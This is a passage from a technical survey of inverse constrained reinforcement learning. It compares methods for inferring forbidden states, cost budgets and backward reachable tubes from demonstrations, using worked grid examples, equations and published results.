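A positive budget also allows for accidents, which Liu and colleagues give as a reason to use one when the environment is random. But a budget doesn't record why the cost arose. On the slippery floor from the earlier example, a robot that always takes the detour has an average cost of 0.01. If someone fits a budget of 0.01 and deploys the system on a dry floor, the robot no longer slips. It can then use the whole budget to cross deliberately in one run out of 400, at four steps per crossing, although the demonstrator never crossed deliberately.

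Gaurav tests how slipping affects a learned cost function in a 7-by-7 grid. The agent has to reach a goal without spending too much time in a costly region, and the learner receives demonstrations and the budget, 0.99. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the cells' true and learned costs. The visit mismatch measures how far the learned policy's pattern of cell visits is from the demonstrator's. Both are averages over five training runs, and the figures without slips come from the main experiment on the same grid.

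| Share of moves that slip | Constraint error | Visit mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 1.29 |

On a grid of 49 cells, an error of 0.08 is equivalent to getting about four cells completely wrong, and 0.02 is equivalent to getting one wrong. So a little slipping improved the learned constraint, but heavy slipping raised the error back to its starting level. Gaurav attributes the improvement to exploration, because slips bring the agent into more states and the algorithm then tries to avoid more of them. At a slip rate of 0.5, the demonstrations are too noisy for this to help.

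The thesis adds that the constrained planner also performs worse as slipping increases, so noisy demonstrations may not account for the whole rise in error. The visit mismatch more than doubles between slip rates of 0.1 and 0.3, while the constraint error hardly changes. Because Gaurav supplied the budget, the results show how well the learner recovers costs under noise in one grid, but leave open the harder question of whether it can distinguish an accidental entry from a permitted one.

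### Doubt about a rule and permission to break it

A learner that has seen too few demonstrations to be sure a rule exists can produce the same number as a learner that is sure of a rule that tolerates some violations.

Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) address the first of these in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier methods returned a single best estimate of the constraints, while theirs returns a probability distribution over possible constraints. The method starts from a prior that favours no particular constraint and proposes a set of forbidden states and a penalty for entering them. It then calculates how a noisily rational planner would behave under that proposal and how probable the demonstrations would be as a result. Repeating this many times produces a sample in which each combination of set and penalty appears in proportion to its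 posterior probability, which is its probability given the demonstrations.

The user can take the most probable combination or average over the sample. Averaging gives each state a probability of belonging to the forbidden set. Papadimitriou and colleagues report that their method is more accurate than earlier ones, and they suggest using the posterior to decide which information to collect next. The method also works with fragments of runs and with demonstrators who don't always act optimally. However, Liu and colleagues point out that it has mainly been tried on problems with finitely many states, because sampling sets of forbidden states is impractical in continuous ones.

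Suppose the posterior gives the zone a value of 0.75. This means there is a 75% probability that the zone is forbidden. It is not a chance constraint that lets the robot cross in 25% of its runs. Either every deliberate crossing breaks the rule or none does, so a robot that crossed in a quarter of its runs would take the same 75% risk of breaking the rule each time.

As informative demonstrations accumulate, the posterior probability that a rule exists moves towards 0 or 1. The estimate of a demonstrator's crossing rate instead becomes more precise, so if the true rate is 25%, the estimate settles near 25%.

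A learner can be almost certain of a rule that the demonstrator sometimes breaks. In the example with twenty runs, the robot crossed in five, a quarter of the total. If there were no rule, each of the fifteen detours would have had a probability of 1.8%, so the posterior would practically exclude that possibility. The crossings also exclude an unbreakable rule, which leaves a penalty of about 1.27. But a sample of sets and penalties contains no budgets or allowed failure probabilities. If the demonstrator was following a 25% limit, the method would still return a penalty, possibly with great confidence.

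*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns a constraint at least as strict as the true one, with a level of confidence the user chooses. The method can also indicate when there are too few demonstrations to reach that level. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, since the system becomes more cautious when it has fewer demonstrations. But 90% confidence in the estimated constraint does not mean the system may violate the constraint in 10% of runs.

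### Which further demonstrations would help

If more demonstrations are available, the most useful are those where the rival explanations predict different behaviour. For the robot, increasing the reward for the short route distinguishes a penalty from the other explanations. Suppose that reward is now 14. A robot with a budget or a chance limit still crosses in 25% of its runs, because it was already using its full allowance. A robot with a penalty of 1.27 crosses in about 95% of them, because the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

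Reducing the reward for the short route helps distinguish lapses from use of an allowance. If that route yields a reward of 5, less than the detour, a robot using up an allowance has no reason to cross, but an operator who enters the zone through inattention may keep doing so. Distinguishing an expected budget from a limit on entry requires changing the length of the crossing. If crossing takes two steps instead of four, a budget of 1 allows twice as many crossings, while a 25% limit allows the same number as before.

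| Explanation | Original task | Short route pays 14 | Short route pays 5 | Crossing takes two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected budget of 1 | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| At most 25% of runs may enter | 25% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Absolute rule, lapses in 25% of runs | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Penalty of 1.27, noisily rational | 25% | 95% | 0.2% | 81% |

These predictions assume that the robot uses its allowance perfectly and that lapses don't depend on reward. If lapses become more frequent when crossing brings more reward, an absolute rule with lapses will look much like a penalty, and someone may have to ask the demonstrator which it is. The tests also need enough runs. With twenty runs and a dividing line between seven and eight crossings, an observer would confuse crossing rates of 25% and 50% about 10% to 13% of the time.

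The same approach works when no run so far has included a violation. Liu and colleagues describe a demonstrator who always takes a path worth 9 and avoids one worth 10 that passes through a particular state. That state may be forbidden, or entering it may carry a penalty of, say, 1.5. If the value of the first path then drops to 8, a demonstrator who is forbidden to enter the state will still take that path, while one who faces the penalty will switch, because the other path is worth 8.5 after the penalty.

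Rankings can substitute for some of these experiments. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) infers constraints of different severity from demonstrations that people have sorted into ranked groups. If people rank every run with a crossing below every clean run, whatever the reward, an absolute rule becomes more plausible. If they rank a run with a crossing above a clean one because its reward is large enough, they are treating the crossing as a cost that reward can offset.

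Different tasks help because a rule that has no effect on one trip may restrict the next. A weight limit on the truck doesn't affect a driver who only delivers to company C, but it matters once the driver has an order for A. Demonstrators with different aims can also help, even on the same task. If a driver in a hurry and a sightseer both avoid a road that would suit each of them, a shared restriction is more likely than a shared preference.

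*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on this idea. Its input is a mixture of runs that aren't labelled by demonstrator, and the user has to specify only how many types of demonstrator there are. The method estimates the probability that each run came from each type, fits a set of preferences to each type, and adds forbidden states that make the pooled runs more likely. It repeats these steps to learn the grouping, preferences and forbidden states together. In the main test, it gets ten runs from each of two types of demonstrator. One type prefers grass and the other prefers rocks, and neither can enter water.

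The method of Shah and colleagues correctly marks the water as forbidden, but also marks some ordinary cells that neither type visited. On a 5-by-5 grid its constraint error is 0.027, against 0.25 for the method of McPherson and colleagues and 0.36 for the neural-network method that Malik, Anwar and colleagues proposed in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Separating the two types seems to account for little of that advantage. When Shah and colleagues ran their method with only one type on the same mixed data, the average error over 50 datasets was 0.027, compared with 0.023 for two types, a difference smaller than the variation between datasets.

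That comparison does not measure the value of a second kind of demonstrator, since both versions learned from grass-lovers and rock-lovers together. A fairer test would compare what the method learns from twenty runs by one type with what it learns from ten runs by each. Demonstrators with different aims can also rule out a preference only if they don't share it, and the experimenters gave both types a dislike of water. Their avoiding it could therefore reflect that dislike as easily as a prohibition.

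The method is also limited to absolute prohibitions, and Shah and colleagues list soft and chance constraints among the things it cannot infer. It considers only states that no demonstrator has visited, so a single crossing by one person removes a state from the candidates. Even after twenty runs without a crossing, the upper bound on the demonstrators' crossing rate is still about 14%.

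## Learning a set of forbidden states

When the evidence points to an absolute rule, the learner still has to work out which states the rule covers. If the demonstrator passed up a run with more reward, that run probably contains a forbidden state. The methods differ mainly in how they infer which of the run's states are forbidden.

For example, suppose a robot on a small grid starts in the lower row, moves one column to the right at each step, and reaches a goal in the same row after four steps. At each step it can stay in its row or move up or down by one, and each change of row subtracts 1 from its reward. The cells between the start and the goal are L1, L2 and L3 in the lower row, M1, M2 and M3 above them in the middle row, and a single top cell, T2, above M2. Cell L2 is forbidden, but the learner doesn't know this.

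### Deducing forbidden states from better runs

Chou, Berenson and Ozay's 2018 method, as Scobee and Sastry summarise it, looks for the constraint in what higher-reward runs contain and the demonstration doesn't. If the demonstrator plans perfectly and the learner knows the reward and the moves, the method can prove that a state is forbidden.

The demonstration L1–M2–L3 has a reward of −2, and only the straight run L1–L2–L3 earns more. The demonstration shows that L1 and L3 are allowed, so L2 must be forbidden. If the demonstration is M1–M2–M3 instead, comparing it with the straight run shows only that at least one of L1, L2 and L3 is forbidden.

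Scobee and Sastry object that the method gives no principle for ranking constraints when several remain possible. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, add that dividing the state space into cells and labelling each one can be impractical when states have many dimensions.

### Choosing the most likely constraints

To rank constraints by how probable they make the demonstrations, Scobee and Sastry use the noisily rational demonstrator of the earlier examples. If U is the forbidden set and ξ is a run that avoids it, then

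$$P(\xi\mid U)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(U)},\qquad Z(U)=\sum_{\xi'\text{ avoids }U}e^{R(\xi')}.$$

A run that enters U has probability zero. For N independent demonstrations,

$$P(\mathcal D\mid U)=\frac{1}{Z(U)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N}e^{R(\xi_i)}.$$

The product doesn't depend on U, so a constraint can raise this probability only by reducing Z(U), which means ruling out runs the demonstrator would otherwise have been likely to take. It must not rule out any demonstration, because that would make the whole expression zero.

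| Run | Reward | Probability with nothing forbidden | Probability with L2 forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1–L2–L3 | 0 | 54.1% | 0% |
| M1–L2–L3 | −2 | 7.3% | 0% |
| L1–L2–M3 | −2 | 7.3% | 0% |
| M1–L2–M3 | −4 | 1.0% | 0% |
| L1–M2–L3 | −2 | 7.3% | 24.2% |
| L1–M2–M3 | −2 | 7.3% | 24.2% |
| M1–M2–L3 | −2 | 7.3% | 24.2% |
| M1–M2–M3 | −2 | 7.3% | 24.2% |
| M1–T2–M3 | −4 | 1.0% | 3.3% |

If the learner could choose any set at all, the best choice would always be to forbid everything absent from the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only constraints on a single state, a single action or a single feature, such as the colour of a tile, and adding them one at a time:

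1. For each candidate that appears in no demonstration, calculate the share m of currently expected runs that include it.
2. Find the candidate with the largest m.
3. If adding it would bring the predicted runs noticeably closer to the observed ones, add it, update the probabilities and repeat. Otherwise stop.

Larger grids have too many runs to list, so an algorithm works forward through time and tracks the share of runs that have already visited each candidate state. It counts a run only once per state, however often the run returns, because one visit is enough to rule the run out.

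The stopping rule uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For observed runs with distribution P_D, it equals

$$\sum_{\xi}P_{\mathcal D}(\xi)\big[\ln P_{\mathcal D}(\xi)-R(\xi)\big]+\ln Z(U).$$

Only the last term depends on U. Adding a candidate that removes a share m of the expected runs multiplies Z by 1 − m, so the divergence falls by −ln(1 − m). Scobee and Sastry use a threshold of 0.1 in their main results, so the algorithm stops once the best remaining candidate would remove less than about 9.5% of the expected runs. This cutoff doesn't change with the number of demonstrations.

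Suppose the learner has two demonstrations, L1–M2–L3 and M1–M2–M3. Only L2 and T2 are missing from both. Forbidding L2 removes 69.7% of the expected runs and lowers the divergence by 1.19, so the algorithm adds it to the forbidden set. Forbidding T2 would then remove 3.3% and lower the divergence by only 0.03, so the algorithm stops, having correctly forbidden only L2.

Given only L1–M2–L3, the algorithm also adds L2 first. But M1 and M3 are now candidates too, and each appears in 52% of the remaining runs. The algorithm adds one and then the other, although both cells are allowed. The proof based on better runs would leave them undecided.

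Choosing one constraint at a time may miss the best combination, but after i choices, the algorithm has removed at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best set of i constraints could remove. This minimum is 75% for two choices and never falls below 63%.

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid with forbidden states, actions and features. From 100 demonstrations it recovered constraints of all three kinds, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that would have been rare even without the ban because the goal was to the right. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted runs matched the data closely, but many of the learned constraints were false.

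The test with people used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle in the middle of the floor. Each grid cell was one foot square. The method found the obstacle but left some of its cells unmarked, because the constraints it had already added made those cells unlikely to be visited. It also marked three cells where there was no obstacle.

### Replacing the list with a neural network

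Checking candidates one by one becomes impractical when states and actions are continuous. Anwar and colleagues keep the likelihood but replace the list with a neural network ζ(s,a), whose output is close to 1 for an allowed state-action pair and close to 0 for a forbidden one. The score of a run, ζ(ξ), is the product of the scores of its steps. The network's parameters θ change in the direction

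$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\ln\zeta(\xi_i)\;-\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta\ln\zeta(\xi)\big],$$

where π is the best policy found under the current constraint. The first term raises the scores of steps in the demonstrations, and the second lowers the scores of steps the policy takes. Where the policy behaves like the demonstrator, the two cancel. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the network, and an extra term pulls scores towards 1 so that the network forbids as little as possible.

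Anwar and colleagues aim for a budget of zero. But the network's output lies strictly between 0 and 1, so every step has some cost and no policy can meet that budget. They say they therefore used a very small budget, though they list it as 0.0 in their settings. Small errors also build up over a long run. If the network scores each of 1,000 steps at 0.999, the whole run scores only 0.37.

One test uses a track where an agent earns 3 points each time it drives onto a dollar-sign tile. An agent given only this reward steps back and forth on one tile instead of doing laps. A single 200-step demonstration was enough for the method to learn to prevent this. The other main tests use two simulated robots, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a four-legged one called Ant. Both move backwards more easily than forwards, and the hidden constraint forbids going more than 3 units behind the starting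 point. The method matched the demonstrator's reward with 10 demonstrations for HalfCheetah and 45 for Ant.

Anwar and colleagues also transferred the Ant's constraint to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a simple point robot with a different reward. Agents using their constraint reached the demonstrator's level. Two comparison methods also produced agents with no violations, but those agents earned less reward than one that ignored the constraint, apparently because the learned constraints ruled out too much. A learned constraint can therefore be poor even when agents using it have few violations.

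### Lapses, slips and unexplored states

Suppose the learner has 99 demonstrations that avoid L2 and one in which the demonstrator entered it by accident. If L2 were allowed, the chance of 99 clean runs in a row would be less than 1 in 10⁵¹. Scobee and Sastry's method still drops L2 from the candidates because it makes no allowance for accidents. If the clean runs cover every cell except L2 and T2, the learned set is empty.

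The network's likelihood responds less abruptly. If it can give L2 its own score z and scores the other cells at 1, it maximises

$$\frac1N\ln z-\ln(0.560+1.289z),$$

where 0.560 is the total weight of the runs that avoid L2, and 1.289 is the weight of those that enter it. The maximum is at z ≈ 0.434/(N − 1), or 0.0044 for 100 demonstrations. This score has the same effect on the predicted runs as a penalty of −ln z, about 5.4, for entering L2, and it reproduces the observed entry rate of 1%. A planner with a budget close to zero would still avoid L2. So the network can keep a rule that the demonstrator once broke, but its score no longer describes an absolute prohibition.

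When movement is random, as on the slippery floor, there may be no policy that always avoids the forbidden states. If one move in ten lands in a random neighbouring cell of the next column, the robot will enter L2 in at least 3% of its runs under any policy. A planner that raises the penalty for violations until they stop will never stop raising it.

Scobee and Sastry suggest interpreting demonstrations from such an environment by assuming that someone has removed every failed run from the dataset, and rescaling the remaining probabilities. For example, if an action ends in a forbidden state 10% of the time, they divide the probabilities of its other outcomes by 0.9. This explains why the recordings contain no failures, but the robot will still slip after deployment. The risk threshold of McPherson and colleagues, described earlier, at least gives the planner a constraint it can meet.

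The learner also misses constraints that barely affect the demonstrator. If T2 is in fact forbidden, the learned set will not include it, and a robot given a later task with a prize in T2 would go straight there.

### States from which failure is inevitable

If L2 and M2 are both forbidden, the only permitted run is M1–T2–M3. L1 is allowed, but it leads only to L2 or M2, so a demonstrator who can plan ahead will never enter it. Forbidding L1 as well would not change the demonstrations.

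The greedy method would start with L1 or L3, which each appear in 76% of the runs expected without a constraint, compared with 70% for L2 and 29% for M2. If it breaks ties by choosing the cell further left, it ends up with L1, M2 and L2, which are exactly the cells where the robot has already failed or can no longer avoid failing.

Control engineers call the states where failure has already happened the *failure set*. The *backward reachable tube* adds every state from which the system cannot avoid failure, even with the best possible control. When disturbances such as wind are possible, engineers assume the worst ones. Unlike the failure set, the tube depends on how the system moves.

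Qadri and colleagues prove that forbidding the failure set and forbidding its tube lead to the same optimal policies. A policy that never fails can't enter the tube, because failure would then be certain. The tube contains the failure set, so a policy that stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set. We therefore can't tell from safe demonstrations which of the two sets the demonstrator meant to avoid.

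They then prove that an idealised learner recovers the tube. It compares how often each state appears in unconstrained behaviour and in the demonstrations:

$$\hat c(s)=\ln\frac{\rho_{\text{unconstrained}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{demonstrator}}(s)},$$

where each ρ is a frequency of visits. The ratio is infinite where the demonstrator never goes. If the demonstrator visits every state outside the tube, the states with an infinite ratio are exactly the tube.

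That condition is hard to meet. On the grid with L2 and M2 forbidden, L3 is harmless, since the robot can go straight from there to the goal. But a robot that starts on the left can reach L3 only through L2 or M2, so no demonstration visits it, and the idealised learner would forbid it too. Demonstrations that start in L3 would correct this. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee and suggest combining demonstrations of many tasks. Methods that favour small sets may not return the whole tube either, because several smaller sets may explain the demonstrations equally well.

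Qadri and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle of radius 1. An agile version could reverse at a speed of 0.9, and a less agile one at only 0.1. The disturbance could push either version at up to 0.6 along each axis. For each version, they collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, applied an existing constraint-learning algorithm, and separately calculated the true tube. The learned sets resembled the tubes, with errors that they attribute to limited coverage. For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. They suggest that earlier studies seemed to recover the failure set because those studies mostly used agile systems.

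### Transfer to another system

Braking distances illustrate the effect on transfer. A car travelling at v m/s that can decelerate at a m/s² needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 10 m/s, a car with strong brakes (5 m/s²) needs 10 metres, and a car with weak brakes (2 m/s²) needs 25. If the failure set is a tree in the road, the tube for each car includes every distance from the tree that is shorter than the car's stopping distance.

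A constraint learned from the car with weak brakes is too cautious for the car with better brakes. It forbids driving at 10 m/s within 25 metres of the tree, although 10 metres would be enough for the better car. In some situations it may leave that car with no permitted policy.

In the other direction, the learned constraint forbids 10 m/s only within 10 metres of the tree, but the weaker car has to start braking at 25 metres. A planner that looks ahead using the weaker car's own brakes will account for this. A controller that checks only whether the next state is forbidden will allow the car to travel at 10 m/s when it is 20 metres from the tree, which is outside the learned set but too close for the car to stop.

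Qadri and colleagues conclude that a constraint transferred from a moderately agile system to a less agile one also leads to excessive caution, but their definitions don't seem to support this. A car that starts outside its own tube can stay outside it indefinitely. The less agile car's tube contains the demonstrator's, so staying outside the larger tube also keeps the car outside the smaller one. The learned constraint therefore doesn't rule out anything the less agile car could do safely. In the braking example, the weaker car must start braking at 25 metres whether it is avoiding the tree or the learned set.

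Qadri and colleagues suggest, as future work, recovering the failure set itself by collecting demonstrations from systems that move differently, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. The most agile demonstrator would limit how close the result could come to the failure set. With the two cars, the states that both constraints forbid at 10 m/s still extend 10 metres from the tree.

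They also suggest learning the constraint from features that don't depend on how the system moves. Anwar and colleagues similarly trained the network on position alone when they transferred the Ant's constraint to the point robot. If the demonstrations with the cars include slow approaches to the tree, a constraint based only on position would allow every place the cars can stop, and the planner would have to work out the safe speeds.

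### Barrier functions learned from demonstrations

For some purposes, the tube is what the designer needs. A *control barrier function* B(x) gives each state x a number that is zero or positive in a region where the system can remain indefinitely. For every state, some control u must satisfy

$$\dot B(x,u)+\alpha(B(x))\ge 0,$$

where Ḃ is the rate at which B changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may decrease, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero at the edge of the region. A *safety filter* takes the control that an ordinary controller proposes and replaces it with the closest one that satisfies this condition.

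Because the region must exclude states from which failure is inevitable, a constraint learner that recovers the tube provides suitable labels. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) builds on this idea. Its method needs the demonstrations, the system's dynamics and a reference controller that pursues the goal while ignoring safety. The method alternates between simulating the controller with a safety filter and training a constraint network to distinguish simulated states from demonstrated ones. The constraint network then labels new simulated states as safe or unsafe, and a second network learns the barrier function from those labels.

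Yang and Sibai tested the method on a simple robot with a round obstacle, an inverted pendulum, a car moving at a fixed speed, and a quadrotor that had to avoid the ground. They used 150 demonstrations for the robot, 100 for the car, and 60 for the quadrotor. For comparison, they trained the barrier function on the same kind of data with true safety labels.

| Task | Collisions, learned labels | Success, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, true labels |
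|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot | 0% | 80.6% | 0% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

Yang and Sibai's method crashed far less often than an older one, which treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe and crashed in 69% of the car runs and 75% of the quadrotor runs. But with their method the quadrotor still crashed eleven times as often as it did with true labels, so their description of the two sets of results as comparable doesn't fit the quadrotor. Part of the gap comes from a shortcut that searches a coarse grid of controls during training. Without it, training took 25% longer and the collision rate fell to 9.3%, still about six times the rate with true labels.

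The results also depend heavily on the threshold above which the constraint network's output counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai used 0.3, 0.4 or 0.6 depending on the task, and recommend choosing the value on validation data, but someone who doesn't know the failure set may have no reliable way to count collisions in that data. The demonstrations' coverage affects the results too. In the simple robot task, the demonstrations stayed close to the obstacle, and the learned constraint marked areas far from it as unsafe.

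### Learning without unsafe data

Most of these methods must try behaviour that may break the rule, which is acceptable in a simulator but often not on a real machine. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* presents CF-KKT, which learns the constraint from safe demonstrations alone. The paper, which Chou co-wrote, reuses the 2018 idea of searching for better runs, but generates them with a learned model of how the system moves.

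CF-KKT represents the constraint by a network g(s,a), with g ≤ 0 for allowed behaviour. Its first source of information is the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe an optimum under constraints. Leaving out the terms for the dynamics, they require

$$\nabla r=\lambda\nabla g,\qquad \lambda\ge0,\qquad \lambda g=0.$$

At the edge of the allowed region, the demonstrator could gain more reward only by leaving the region, so the direction of greater reward points straight across the boundary. Away from the edge, λ is zero and no small change should increase the reward. Each demonstrated step gives some evidence of the boundary's position and orientation.

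The second source is imagined alternatives to the demonstrations. The method takes a short stretch of a demonstration, randomly changes the actions, and uses the learned model to predict the result. It then adds the predicted reward over that stretch to an estimate of the reward the system could still get afterwards, and compares this total with the total for the original actions. If the altered version has the higher total, the method treats it as a violation and raises g along it.

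The paper proves that such a stretch must contain a violation if the demonstrator is optimal and both the model and the estimate of later reward are exact. An exact estimate would be minus infinity for a state with no safe continuation, so under these assumptions the method flags only stretches that enter the failure set. In practice, the method fits the estimate to the demonstrator's later rewards. Since the demonstrator never entered the tube, the estimate may be too high there, and the method may learn to forbid part of the tube as well.

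The first tests with an unknown constraint shape use four mazes. CF-KKT's learned regions overlapped the true ones by 0.71 on average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also receives data that may contain violations, scored 0.43. For this comparison, each method had to mark 15% of the map as unsafe. The next table gives the share of time steps in violation when a planner used each constraint.

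| Maze | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | True constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Wide | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Disk | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Zigzag | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% |

Even with the true constraint, the robot sometimes cut corners while following its planned path, so not every violation in the table comes from a wrong constraint.

On five simulated walking and running robots, CF-KKT learned from 50,000 demonstrated steps, while ICSDICE also received 200,000 steps of other behaviour. CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97%. The largest reduction was on an Ant task, from 87.5 to 2.8 violations per 1,000 steps. On a version of the Ant task with a blocked area, violations fell from 82.3 to 15.3 per 1,000 steps. The robots still broke the constraints, which were meant to be absolute.

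When the designer already knows the form of the constraint, a simpler version of the approach can estimate its position from one demonstration. In the HalfCheetah task, it put the boundary at −2.98, close to the true value of −3. In the blocked Ant task, its estimate of −2.05 forbade almost a full unit of safe ground. The paper links this error to demonstrations that were further from optimal. ICSDICE erred in the opposite direction, and its estimate of −3.99 allowed almost a full unit of forbidden ground.

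CF-KKT still needs a known, differentiable reward and separate tuning for each environment. The alternatives it generates are also only as good as the learned model, which is trained solely on safe behaviour but must predict what happens outside it.

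## Learning a cost function when the budget is fixed in advance

The delivery robot crosses the restricted zone in 25% of its runs, which uses up its expected budget of 1. A forbidden set cannot describe this behavior, because the robot would never cross the zone if it were forbidden and would always cross it if it were allowed. Gaurav and colleagues handle such demonstrators by learning a cost function for a budget that the user supplies.

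### Alternating between policies and costs

Their method keeps a list Π of the policies it has found so far. It starts with an arbitrary cost function and repeats two steps:

1. Find the policy with the highest average reward whose average cost is within β, and add it to the list.
2. Change the cost function so that the cheapest policy on the list becomes as expensive as possible, while the demonstrator's average cost stays within β.

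The second step solves

$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb E_\pi[C]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{E}[C]\le\beta,$$

where E stands for the demonstrator. The procedure ends when the newest policy behaves like the demonstrator.

For the delivery robot, two rounds are enough. Let x be the total cost of the short route and y the total cost of the detour. Both start at zero, so the best policy is to cross every time, for a reward of 10. The demonstrator crosses in 25% of its runs, so the second step maximises x subject to 0.25x + 0.75y ≤ 1, which gives x = 4 and y = 0. With these costs and a budget of 1, the robot can cross in at most 25% of its runs, the same share as the demonstrator.

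The learner has recovered the right total for the short route, but this task doesn't determine how to divide it among the cells. It could assign 1 to each of the four cells in the zone, or all 4 to a single cell just outside it.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Gaurav and colleagues prove that the procedure ends with a policy that generates the same runs as the demonstrator's. They assume that rewards are never negative, that the number of possible policies is finite, and that no other policy has the same average reward as the demonstrator's.

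The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the procedure has stopped at a different policy. The demonstrator's policy was always within budget, so every policy on the list must earn at least as much reward, and by the third assumption it must earn more. Now consider a cost proportional to reward:

$$\hat c(s,a)=\frac{\beta\, r(s,a)}{\mathbb E_E[R]}.$$

Under this cost function, the demonstrator's average cost is exactly β, and every policy on the list costs more than β. The second step could therefore have put all of them over budget, and the procedure would not have stopped.

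This cost function shows that the theorem guarantees the right behaviour only in the original task. The robot's demonstrator earns 7 on average, so ĉ gives the short route a cost of 10/7 and the detour a cost of 6/7. With a budget of 1, the best policy again crosses the zone in 25% of its runs. But the constraint now only stops the robot from earning more than 7 on average, whether or not it enters the zone. If a new route opened that avoided the zone and earned 9, the robot could combine it with the short route and average 9.25 under the true constraint. Under ĉ, it could still average no more than 7. The procedure would not choose ĉ in this example, because a cost of 4 separates the policies better.

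The uniqueness assumption fails whenever the demonstrator alternates between equally good options. Suppose the zone is off limits and the robot detours left in half its runs and right in the other half, earning 6 either way. Once "always left" and "always right" are both on the list, no cost function can put both over budget without also putting the demonstrator over budget, because the demonstrator's cost is the average of the two. The procedure may then stop at "always left", which respects the rule but produces different runs from the demonstrator's. Gaurav's thesis states the theorem without this assumption, but the proof still uses it.

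The other two assumptions are milder. Adding a constant to every reward can make them all nonnegative without changing the ranking of policies, as long as all runs have the same length. If runs can end early, the added constant favors policies that prolong them. Finite numerical precision makes the number of policies finite, but the algorithm is then only guaranteed to stop once it has tried all of them.

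### The practical version

In practice, the learner has recorded runs instead of the demonstrator's policy, and maximizing the minimum cost over a growing list of past policies is difficult. Gaurav and colleagues therefore replace the second step with a simpler one that raises the average cost of a mixture of all these policies. They acknowledge that this gives up the convergence guarantee, but report that the method still converged in their experiments.

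The guarantee fails because a mixture's average cost can exceed the budget even when one of its policies is within budget. If two past policies cost 8 and 0.5, an equal mixture costs 4.25 on average, far above a budget of 1. But the planner can still return to the second policy, which is within budget. The original step would have concentrated on that policy.

The cost function is a neural network with outputs between 0 and 1. Its training minimises

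$$-\,\mathbb E_{\text{mix}}[C]+15\,\max\big(0,\ \mathbb E_E[C]-\beta\big),$$

so costs rise wherever the past policies go, until the demonstrator's average exceeds the budget and the second term pushes back. Gaurav and colleagues tried weights of 1.5, 15 and 150, and found 1.5 too weak.

Where past policies and the demonstrator visit the same states, one term raises the costs that the other lowers. To reduce this conflict, the method first trains a density model on the demonstrations to estimate how typical a state-action pair is of the demonstrator. A pair counts as unfamiliar if its negative log-probability is more than one standard deviation above the demonstrator's mean. Each run's weight is its share of unfamiliar steps, and policies with many such steps get more weight in the mixture. Gaurav and colleagues describe the improvement from this weighting as minor. The mixture itself matters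 more. On one of their grids, the method diverged or cycled when it used only the latest policy.

On simpler tasks, the policy step alternates between reducing the average cost until it is within budget and improving the reward while ignoring the budget. Gaurav explains that combining the two goals with a large weight on the budget left the planner stuck with poor policies that stayed within budget. Alternating keeps the policy only approximately within budget.

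### Two measures of success

Gaurav evaluates the results with the same two measures as in the slipping experiment. The *constraint error* is an average over a grid D of states or state-action pairs:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\big(c(s,a)-c_{\text{true}}(s,a)\big)^2.$$

The *visit distance*, listed earlier as the visit mismatch, is the Wasserstein distance between the learned policy's and the demonstrator's visit counts, each normalized to sum to 1. It is the least effort needed to turn one set of counts into the other, where effort is the amount moved times the distance it moves. Its scale depends on the task, so values are comparable only between methods on the same task.

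The constraint error can be large even if the learned constraint permits exactly the same policies as the true one. Gaurav attributes this to the fact that multiplying all costs and the budget by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are permitted. For example, a cost of 10 per step with a budget of 10 is equivalent to a cost of 1 with a budget of 1, but the squared error between the two costs is 81 in every costly cell.

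With a fixed budget and outputs between 0 and 1, this problem is smaller in the experiments. But costs can still be wrong in places no policy would visit, without affecting behaviour. On a grid of 49 cells, 15 such wrong labels would produce an error of 0.31. Conversely, one missing cell in a barrier barely raises the error, but the planner may send every run through the gap.

### Results on grids and simulated robots

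The synthetic tests use two 7-by-7 grids and two versions of CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole. In the first CartPole task, the cart should stay to the right of a line. In the second, it must not move further outwards when already far from the middle. The tests with simulated robots use Ant and HalfCheetah, but the limit is stricter than before, at 1 unit behind the starting point instead of 3.

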